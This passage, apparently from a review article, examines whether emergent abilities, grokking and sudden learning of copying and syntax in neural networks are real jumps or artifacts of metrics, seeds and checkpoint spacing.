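Something like this happens in real training runs, because a model has to learn how multiple-choice exams work as well as the facts they test. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of asking the same question. One example asks whether the Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options and the model has to produce "B". In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers check whether the model gives "iron" a higher probability than the other three answers.

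OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored at chance on the lettered version of MMLU until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, and then its score rose sharply. On the cloze version it was already above chance during that period, so it could identify some correct answers before it could pick the matching letter. But cloze scores level off in strong models, which makes them less useful there. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 percent on lettered ARC Challenge questions and only 69.0 percent on the cloze version.

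In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) found a similar pattern outside multiple-choice exams. Asking a model which of two sentences is more grammatical is more demanding than checking which one it assigns a higher probability, because the model also has to understand the request. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions of several tasks, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

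If much of the MMLU jump comes from unfamiliarity with the exam, training on similar questions should move it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested this with 56 models. They first confirmed that the jump on lettered MMLU, between 10²² and 10²³ training operations, remains sharp under the Brier score. They then gave the models from before November 2023, which had seen less exam-like material, further training on questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks.

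| Practice questions | Training operations at which MMLU scores leave chance | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The last column gives the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight-line fit against the logarithm of training compute. After training on 64,000 questions, the takeoff point fell to about 1/23 of the original compute, and most of the bend was gone. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that cloze scoring gives a smoother curve, even when the score is plain accuracy.

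The jump on lettered MMLU is thus a real change in what the models can do, but it is a poor measure of when they acquire the knowledge MMLU is meant to test. Learning the format does not explain everything Du and colleagues observed. Scores on RACE, a reading exam given in a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, while scores on GSM8K, which has no answer options, rose above chance at the same loss as those on MMLU. They suspect that the four tests on which scores rose late are simply harder. With practice on math problems, GSM8K scores began to rise in smaller models too, so a model may need to get used to a type of task even when there are no letters to learn.

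### Two hundred runs of the same model

All these experiments compare models that developers had each trained only once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed.

The researchers first trained small models to add. The models wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, with markers to help them line up the digits. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits, so a model passed only if its method worked on numbers longer than any it had seen. The researchers trained 200 models at each size, each from a different random seed, and varied the number of layers and the width of each layer separately. For a second task, counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per size.

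At many model sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs solving most of the long problems, others solving almost none, and few in between. The shape of a conventional scaling curve, with one run per size, depended on the seed. Some seeds gave a sudden breakthrough and others a nearly straight line, although the models had the same data and settings. A larger network needs a different set of starting values, so a seed has no consistent meaning across model sizes, and each curve was in effect a series of unrelated draws.

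Exact match could have created the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error score:

error = average over test problems of (the highest loss on any token of the answer)

They computed each token's loss given the correct earlier tokens, so that one mistake would not affect the rest of the answer. They used the highest token loss as the score because errors were rare, and an average over a long answer would have hidden them. The maximum of several continuous quantities is continuous, so this score has no cut-off that could split the runs into two groups. The addition runs still formed two clusters, but in the counting task the failed runs were more spread out.

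### How a gradual change produces a jump

Suppose a share q of training runs succeeds at a given model size. If successful runs score s on average and failed runs score f, the average over all runs is

mean = q·s + (1 − q)·f

which rises in proportion to q. The most common result behaves differently. If both clusters are about equally tight, it stays near f as long as q is below one half and switches to s when q passes one half.

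In a hypothetical example with five model sizes, successful runs score 90 percent, failed runs score 0, and q rises evenly.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed, q | Mean score over many runs | Most common score | One run per size: lab A | One run per size: lab B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 45% | tie | 0% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 63% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
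| 5 | 0.9 | 81% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Lab A would report that the skill emerges at the fourth size, and lab B that it emerges at the second, though both measured their models correctly. A lab that trains one model per size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump like these. It has a 41 percent chance of seeing at least one larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded, which it would probably attribute to noise. A lab can see the gradual rise in q only if it trains many models at each size. With five runs at the middle size, the standard error of the estimated share is 22 percentage points, and with 200 runs it is 3.5.

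The real addition runs followed this pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the mean rose more gradually. The share of runs above 20 percent accuracy also rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs, with one exception between two and three layers.

These results count against both sides of the debate over emergent abilities. The gap between successful and failed runs remained under a continuous score, which the Stanford team had expected to turn jumps into smooth curves. A given model either had a method that worked on longer numbers or did not. Two models of the same size could differ completely, and a lucky small model could beat an unlucky large one, so there was no single size at which the skill appeared. This conflicts with Wei and colleagues' description of emergent abilities as ones that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The plain-language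 summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference concludes that a single model is a poor guide to what models of its size can do.

Changes in q can make larger models look worse. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the researchers widened the network. Accuracy improved throughout among runs that scored above 50 percent, so the dip came from a lower share of successful runs.

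### The smallest model that can learn the task

One change in the addition experiments was abrupt even across 200 seeds. At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the longer numbers. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. (An attention head is a unit that lets the model draw on earlier tokens.) These runs formed a separate high-scoring group as soon as they appeared, rather than starting out mediocre and pulling away from the rest as the models grew.

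Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. In the counting task, single-layer models failed on longer sequences at every width, though they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. A size threshold of the kind Wei and colleagues had in mind may therefore exist, but well below the size at which most runs succeed. If a researcher trains one model per size, the first success will often be at a size above the minimum, and the plot will make the required size look larger than it is.

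It is hard to say whether this change is strictly a discontinuity. Depth increases in whole layers, so it cannot be sampled between two and three, and width increased in whole attention heads. Two hundred failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

### Eighty restarts on MMLU

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers reused two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole network on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this 80 times per mixture, with different random values each time, although an appendix gives 20, apparently for the larger model.

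With 5 percent MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they did not produce a valid answer letter. With 10 percent MMLU questions, the models split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other 25 percent or higher. With more than 20 percent MMLU questions, all 80 models scored around 25 percent or higher. The larger model consistently reached that level with only 10 percent MMLU questions.

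The two clusters also appeared in the loss on the correct answers. For the smaller model at 10 percent, the researchers applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. The p-value was below 0.001, so a single-peaked distribution would rarely produce a distance this large. The loss sometimes revealed clusters that accuracy had hidden, such as those among models that all scored near zero. But the models' loss on their training text had one smooth peak.

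A significant dip test on the loss does not quite prove that there are two kinds of model. Loss cannot fall below zero, so successful models cluster near zero even if their log-odds differ widely, and a single broad peak in log-odds can become two peaks in loss. A histogram of log-odds would be a stricter test. For MMLU, the accuracy scores make two kinds of model more plausible, since a model that cannot produce a valid letter behaves differently from one that guesses.

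The experiment is weaker evidence about the original MMLU jump. A network with two randomized layers still contains most of what it learned in its first training run, so the 80 models share a training history, unlike 80 models trained separately. The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had relearned the answer format, and many models in the upper cluster did no better than guessing. The larger model also went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so some of the larger model's greater reliability may come from the extra training.

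Other experiments avoid the shortcut. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions, using 80 random seeds per setting. Most six-layer models learned the correct grammatical rule and scored 100 percent on the hardest sentences, but some learned a simpler wrong rule and scored zero. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* extends the work to Pythia language models, using ten seeds per size.

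It is still unclear how much chance affects when large models start to score above guessing on MMLU. The three models that Du and colleagues trained all did so at a loss of about 2.2, whereas one would expect different losses if chance determined the timing. This suggests that runs with trillions of tokens vary less than the small and partly randomized ones, but the comparison uses only one seed per size.

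## Grokking: a late jump in test accuracy

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but starts to get unseen examples right only much later. Unlike the jumps discussed so far, grokking can happen in very small networks, on tasks simple enough for researchers to work out what the network has learned. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), which studied networks learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

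Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number from 0 to 96 that gives x when multiplied by y, after subtracting multiples of 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, one more than 97. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to infer from the examples how the numbers relate to each other.

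The network reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training problems before step 1,000. It showed very little sign of learning on the held-out problems until about step 100,000, and its accuracy on them approached 100 percent only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the held-out problems rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before falling. Many developers would have stopped the run long before then and concluded that the network could only memorize.

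The length of the delay depends on the setup. When the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the problems in a task about combining permutations, removing 1 percent of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. The researchers left weight decay out of the division run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every step and helps networks generalize. Some networks never generalize. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer with 10.6 million parameters still failed all 40 held-out arithmetic problems after 1.5 million steps.

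A late jump on a graph could mean that the network learned the rule late, that its accuracy rose abruptly, or that something inside it changed abruptly. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Is the delay real?

When a network's output is a number rather than a choice from a list, researchers have to decide how close to the target counts as correct. A common definition is

accuracy = share of examples with |output − target| ≤ θ

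where θ is a threshold that the researchers choose. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, tested how much this choice matters. They used a task from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs, and plotted the accuracy of a single training run with several values of θ. Some thresholds gave a striking late jump in test accuracy and others did not. The test loss followed the training loss throughout, so the apparent grokking came from the threshold.

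Suppose the training error after t steps is 1/t and the test error is always 0.009 higher. If all examples in each set have the same error, accuracy on that set jumps from 0 to 100 percent when its error falls to the threshold θ.

| Threshold θ | Training accuracy jumps at step | Test accuracy jumps at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.009 | 111 | never |

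Kumar and his co-authors argue that if test loss falls later than training loss, test accuracy will also rise later than training accuracy, but that the reverse isn't always true. They illustrate this with a network learning modular addition. It answered all the training problems correctly after about 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its training loss was about 0.06. Its test loss fell below 0.06 after 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, when its test accuracy also rose. If correct answers require the loss to fall to a certain level, a test loss that falls late will reach that level late. But as the table shows, test accuracy can jump late even if the two losses fall together.

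The first half of the argument has exceptions. Accuracy depends only on which answer the network ranks first, while the loss also depends on how confident it is. A network that is right on most test problems but extremely confident in its few errors could become less confident late in training, which would lower its test loss without a jump in accuracy. The argument works better for modular arithmetic, where test accuracy starts near zero.

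By this standard, the delay in the original division experiment is real. Held-out loss and accuracy both improved late, and the researchers had no threshold to choose because each answer was either right or wrong.

However, whether the delay occurs on a given task depends on how the network is set up and trained. Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to an early "lazy" phase, in which the network fits the training data with its initial features before learning more useful ones. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant prolongs this phase. In a one-layer transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 eliminated the delay, and raising the output multiplier from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. The researchers consider the lazy phase sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

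*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) instead identifies the overall size of the weights as the variable that controls how long the delay lasts. The weights do not have to shrink for grokking to occur, since Kumar's team observed grokking while the weights were growing.

### Rounding errors and overconfidence

Part of the delay comes from updates that reduce the loss without changing any answers. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that once a network has fitted its training data, most of each update goes into making the logits larger. With two possible answers, for instance, increasing the gap between their logits from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005, but the network still picks the same answer.

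The researchers designed an optimizer that removes the part of each update that only rescales the weights. One network trained this way reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. They also removed the delay by giving each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own symbol, which made the problems harder to memorize.

If the logits keep growing, they eventually cause rounding errors. In 32-bit precision, adding less than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves it unchanged, so the softmax rounds the correct answer's probability to exactly 1 once its logit is far enough above the others. The loss then becomes zero, as does the correct answer's gradient, which training uses to adjust the parameters. In networks without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when these errors began, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit precision. With a modified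 softmax that avoids the errors, the networks generalized without weight decay. Rounding can therefore prevent generalization, and the growth of the logits helps explain why generalization comes late.

Rounding can also cause abrupt changes. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) showed that when a network is confident enough in the correct answer, standard software rounds that answer's gradient to zero but not those of the wrong answers. As training continues, confidence on some examples drifts back below that level, and the missing gradients suddenly return. Common optimizers divide each update by the size of recent gradients, which by then are tiny, so the network takes a huge step and its loss spikes.

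In one run on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, such a spike cut test accuracy from 61 to 23 percent. With the corrected calculation, accuracy rose to 85 percent. The drop was a real change in the network's behavior, so using a different score would not have removed it, but a fault in the training software caused it. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the correction raised final test accuracy from 94 to 100 percent and made all five seeds generalize sooner. Barron and colleagues add that such extreme confidence is uncommon in standard large-scale training.

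### Is the jump in accuracy real?

The climb in test accuracy looks sudden partly because the original graph has a logarithmic horizontal axis, which compresses later steps. The stretch from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 is as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. The climb may have taken up to 900,000 steps, or nine-tenths of the run.

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, proposed measuring sharpness by fitting the same S-shaped curve to training and test accuracy:

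accuracy(t) = a · erf(s(t − t\*)) + b

Here erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1, t\* is the step at the midpoint of the rise, and s is the steepness. The constants a and b are half the height of the rise and the accuracy at its midpoint. For a rise from 0 to 100 percent, both are 0.5, and accuracy climbs from 8 to 92 percent in 2/s steps. Two ratios then describe a run:

relative gap = t\*(test) / t\*(training) − 1

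relative sharpness = s(test) / s(training)

Researchers can compare tasks and networks that learn at very different speeds because each run is measured against its own training curve. The fit also makes the estimates less sensitive to noise at individual steps.

Suppose training accuracy reaches its midpoint at step 100 with s = 0.1, and test accuracy reaches its midpoint at step 1,000 with s = 0.02. The relative gap is 9 and the relative sharpness is 0.2. The main part of the rise takes 20 steps for training accuracy and 100 for test accuracy. On a logarithmic axis, however, steepness at the midpoint is proportional to s × t\*, which is 10 for the training curve and 20 for the test curve, so the test curve looks twice as steep even though its rise takes five times as long.

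In both settings that Miller and colleagues examined, sharpness fell as the relative gap grew, so a long delay is not evidence of an abrupt change. One setting was a small network trained to determine whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers lengthened the delay by adding irrelevant random bits, a technique from *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023). That paper also reported grokking in linear regression and other simple models.

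The other setting was a linear model whose output counted as correct only if its squared error was below 10⁻¹⁰. The jump in accuracy therefore came from applying a threshold to a smoothly falling loss, so the measure describes the accuracy curve and not necessarily the change in the model. The fitted function is continuous by definition, so even an excellent fit cannot distinguish a very steep rise from a discontinuity. Relative sharpness is also hard to apply when training accuracy jumps at the very start.

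### What changes inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a network that had grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted the training data quickly, but its test accuracy approached 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs.

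The network had learned to add by rotation. It represented each number as an angle on several circles, using the sines and cosines of w·a and w·b, where a and b are the inputs, w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It combined these to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b). For each candidate answer c, its logit was then approximately a weighted sum of

cos(w(a + b − c))

over five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. One frequency is not enough, because at k = 14 an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, that answer scores only 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

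To check this explanation, the researchers removed individual frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five key frequencies substantially increased the loss. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the other components were slightly harmful.

They then defined two progress measures, continuous scores that change before the visible jump and are linked to its cause. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its logits keep only the key frequencies, so it measures how well the rotation method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network does without that method. The two measures divide training into three stages.

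| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the long plateau, the network was already forming the circuit for solving unseen problems, and it increasingly used that circuit even on the problems it had memorized. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the remaining memorization. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages and finds that weight decay prunes the frequencies the network does not need.

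The internal change was therefore much more gradual than the accuracy curve, but not uniform. Restricted loss changed slope when grokking began, and the size of the weights fell sharply during cleanup. Cleanup lasted about 4,600 epochs, so the drop was steep but continuous.

The progress measures would not have given advance warning of the jump, because Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the finished network. They acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

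### Is grokking a phase transition in the physicist's sense?

In a finite physical system, even a true phase transition looks rounded, so physicists check whether the change keeps getting sharper as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to modular addition, using the modulus p as the system size. They varied the share of all problems included in the training set and measured networks late in training, so the test does not show how abruptly a network changes over time.

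They trained transformers of one fixed design on 13 prime values of p from 53 to 251, with 50 seeds per setting, and then on six primes up to 397. They measured how far the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few patterns:

m = log(variance along the five main directions / variance along all others)

As p increased, the rise in m became steeper. They also calculated a statistic from physics that describes how m varies between seeds:

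U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets denote averages over seeds. At a phase transition, curves of U for different system sizes should cross at about the same value of the control variable, and these crossed when the training set contained roughly 40 percent of the problems. The peak variation between seeds also kept growing with p, as it should at a phase transition. A model in which it leveled off fitted the data much worse.

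This is better evidence for a phase transition than a single steep curve. However, the largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, and the researchers compared growth with only one formula for leveling off. They also could not determine whether the transition is continuous or involves a jump between two states. One statistic gave weak evidence of a jump for the largest primes, but the results from different seeds formed a single cluster near the transition, and two coexisting states should produce two clusters.

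Two papers describe a phase transition during training. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) measures how the largest bursts in the gradients grow with network size. The scaling exponent rose continuously from 0.90 to 1.20 around the time of grokking. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) finds similar patterns in both types of network. However, a continuously rising exponent is not evidence that the transition is discontinuous.

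### Grokking during language model pretraining

Small networks can grok after seeing the same few thousand examples thousands of times, but language models usually see most of their training text only about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for grokking in ten training checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It found no single late jump across all tasks, but it did report "local" grokking, in which loss on a group of training texts leveled off well before accuracy rose on related test questions.

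Their method partly creates these jumps. They mainly analyzed questions that the model eventually answered correctly and consistently, and grouped them by the checkpoint at which this began. Accuracy within each group must therefore be 100 percent from that checkpoint onward and lower before it, even if overall accuracy rises steadily. They had ten checkpoints, so they could time a jump only to within about a tenth of the run. Their use of the word "memorization" is also a problem, because the model may already have a low loss on a text before training reaches it. The researchers acknowledge that earlier studies might have counted this as generalization.

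Their evidence of internal change does not depend on grouping the test questions. OLMoE processes each token with a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of training texts had leveled off, the model's choices of experts for different texts kept becoming more similar. The correlations between this similarity and test accuracy were at least 0.92 in absolute value. But each correlation uses at most ten checkpoints, all from the period when accuracy was rising, and any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated.

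## Copying and syntax: abrupt learning within a training run

The sudden changes in language models with the strongest evidence happen during training, as a model learns to copy text or handle grammar. Researchers have seen continuous scores rise sharply, with matching changes inside the model. They have also altered the model's internals to bring the ability forward or hold it back.

An early example of abrupt learning was the formation of induction heads, a type of attention head. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far and collects information from them in proportion to those weights. An induction head uses this to continue repeated text. After A B … A, it attends to the first occurrence and predicts B. Barez and colleagues recount that Olsson and colleagues saw these heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which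 the models became much better at using earlier text. Induction heads form very early at any model size, provided the model has at least two layers and several heads, according to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025).

### Copying in fifty training runs

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for such moments in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One prompt contained a string ending in 9, followed by the same string without its last token, so the correct next token was 9. They counted the ability as having emerged if the finished model ranked 9 first, meaning greedy decoding would pick it, and they dated the emergence to the first checkpoint that ranked 9 first.

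All ten models succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied from seed to seed.

Whether the correct token ranks first is an all-or-nothing measure, so the researchers also plotted its probability. The probability stayed very small until the checkpoint before emergence, then rose sharply. They found the same pattern on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people a sentence refers to.

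### Inserting later attention patterns into an earlier model

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it:

1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention weights.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replaced one head's weights with the later ones. Everything else stayed as it was, including the information the head collected from each token.
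3. They measured how much the probability of the correct token rose, and repeated this for every head.
4. They set aside heads that had merely shifted attention to the first token at every position, a common habit known as an attention sink.
5. They ranked the remaining heads and inserted the patterns of the top 16 together.

This recovered most of the later model's performance, and inserting more heads recovered more. In the copying task, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both. The earlier checkpoint could already do the rest of the task if its heads attended to the right tokens.

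This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the ability appeared. But they chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large recovery more likely. The experiment also does not show how quickly the attention patterns formed.

A single prompt makes the ability look more unified than it is. When the researchers tried several strings, the same model learned to copy them at different times, so an average over many strings would rise more gradually than the curve for any one. They compared the important heads only in the seven 410-million-parameter models that could copy every string. The other three apparently failed on at least one, although all ten had solved the original prompt. On average, two strings shared 6 of their top 16 heads, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. In one model they shared only 2.

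### A task with a known attention pattern

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani's team built a task where it is known. The model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. A 16 × 16 matrix records which input bits determine each output bit, so each row is the correct attention pattern for one output bit.

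The loss of a one-layer transformer stayed flat for long stretches, with sharp drops in between. The researchers split the loss by output bit and found that each drop came from the model learning one row of the matrix. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted together from roughly even attention towards the correct pattern for a single row. With a different seed, the model learned the rows in a different order and at different times.

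The task itself helps explain the sharp drops. Knowing two of the three relevant bits leaves both answers equally likely, so a model gets no benefit from finding just two. A continuous score cannot remove this all-or-nothing rule because it is part of the task.

The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions during training. This replaced the series of drops with one smooth, very fast drop. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight inputs, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but learned the task in under 1,000 with it. Learning was slow because the model had to find the right inputs, since the calculation itself was easy.

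In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer to add neighboring numbers modulo 17. The share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the early rise came during a plateau in which the loss barely fell. Multiplying the attention on those positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. Giving the network its final embeddings or its final non-attention layers at the start of training did not remove the plateau. As in the modular addition experiments on grokking, a sudden improvement followed slower internal progress, but here every training step used fresh examples, so the model had no fixed training set to memorize.

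### Syntax in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied how BERT learns grammar. BERT is a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The researchers trained it with three seeds and tracked two scores:

- The attention score measured whether heads linked grammatically related words, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "builds ugly nests". For each type of relation, the researchers took the best head and counted how often the word it attended to most was the right one.
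- The grammar score came from BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". It was the share of pairs in which the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability.

In all three runs, the attention score shot up within a brief window, at the start of a steep fall in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The grammar score began to climb soon afterwards. The researchers dated each change to the step t that maximizes

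[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the score and Δ a fixed number of steps. This is the point where the curve bends upward most. Every curve has such a point, so the formula can date a transition but cannot show that it was abrupt.

Both scores have a built-in threshold, and Chen and colleagues checked whether it had created the jumps. They replaced the attention score with the amount of attention on the correct word, and the grammar score with

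p / (p + p̄)

where p is the model's probability for the correct sentence and p̄ its probability for the incorrect one. Both transitions remained clear. They also remained when the researchers replaced training steps on the horizontal axis with measures of how far the weights had moved, which makes it unlikely that the optimizer had simply started taking larger steps.

The second formula is still an S-shaped function of the log-odds, but a model that starts undecided between two sentences is at the steepest part of the curve, where steady progress would show immediately. The scale is therefore less likely to explain a flat start here than when the probability starts close to zero.

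The researchers also penalized attention between grammatically related words during training. The jump in the attention score disappeared, and after 100,000 steps the grammar score was 67 percent, compared with 74 percent for ordinary BERT. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of attention is necessary for complex grammar. But guessing would score 50 percent, so the model had clearly learned a good deal of grammar without it. Rewarding such attention made the jump come earlier, but left the grammar score at 74 percent and made the model worse at predicting words.

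Comparing finished models would not have revealed the connection, because the attention score did not correlate with the grammar score across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may have affected something closely related to syntactic attention, and that a different architecture or better optimizer settings might make the jumps disappear.

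### What happens between checkpoints

A jump between two checkpoints shows only that the change happened somewhere between them. For most of training, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The probability of the correct token could have risen in a single step or gradually across the whole gap. In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, attention improved noticeably between steps 50 and 150, and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would have missed this. The Pythia results therefore support a steep change within about 0.7 percent of the training run, but they do not establish a discontinuity.

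More closely spaced checkpoints could narrow this down. Baherwani's team tested some new 160-million-parameter models every ten steps to compare types of training data, but none of them learned the copying task within the 5,000 training steps.

Gaps between checkpoints are often much wider. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked attention sinks in three models with about a billion active parameters, using ten checkpoints each. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads acting as sinks rose from 7 percent to 70 percent between neighboring checkpoints. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but the checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training run. The paper also counted a head as a sink only if its attention to the first token exceeded a fixed threshold, so the share could jump if many heads crossed that threshold at similar times, even if each head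 changed gradually.

Wide spacing between checkpoints can also distort measurements of what changed inside a network. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) identifies the main directions in which a network's parameters move during training. When the researchers kept only every tenth checkpoint, widening the spacing from 100 steps to 1,000, the overlap between the five leading directions and the original five fell to 0.53, where 1 would mean no change.

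Even when measurements are closely spaced, a jump may depend on the scale used. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained existing models to prefer one word over a near-synonym, such as "shame" over "guilt", and measured the result after every update. A score based on the models' probabilities sometimes made most of its change in a single update. The jumps persisted even when they froze the token vectors, so a sudden rearrangement of those vectors could not be the cause. They attribute the jumps to the softmax, which can turn a slow drift in the logits into a rapid change in probability. Freezing the vectors does not prove this on its own, because other parts of the model could still change.

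The same could happen over a longer run, since a steady rise in log-odds can look like a plateau followed by a sudden jump when plotted as probability, as in the example of the seven models and the harmful request. Baherwani's team plotted probabilities, so plotting the log-odds at the earlier checkpoints would be a useful further test.

### Why the overall loss stays smooth

The training loss usually falls smoothly, even if models learn individual skills abruptly, because it is an average over many kinds of token and each skill helps with only a few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 1,000 and raises the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. If a model learns a hundred such skills at scattered times, the average loss falls by 0.45 in steps too small to notice.

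Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such hidden steps in a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. They first grouped the digits of the answers by how the loss on each one fell during training. This separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1, since no group was more than 51 percent carries. They then split each change in loss into contributions from different directions in the network's parameter space. Grouping by these contributions produced a group with 97 percent carries.

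The method also found similar groups in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. But Kangaslahti and colleagues count a group as having a hidden breakthrough if the sharpest bend in its loss curve comes after the overall loss has leveled off, even if that bend is mild. Their count therefore shows that different skills develop at different times, but not how abruptly they develop.

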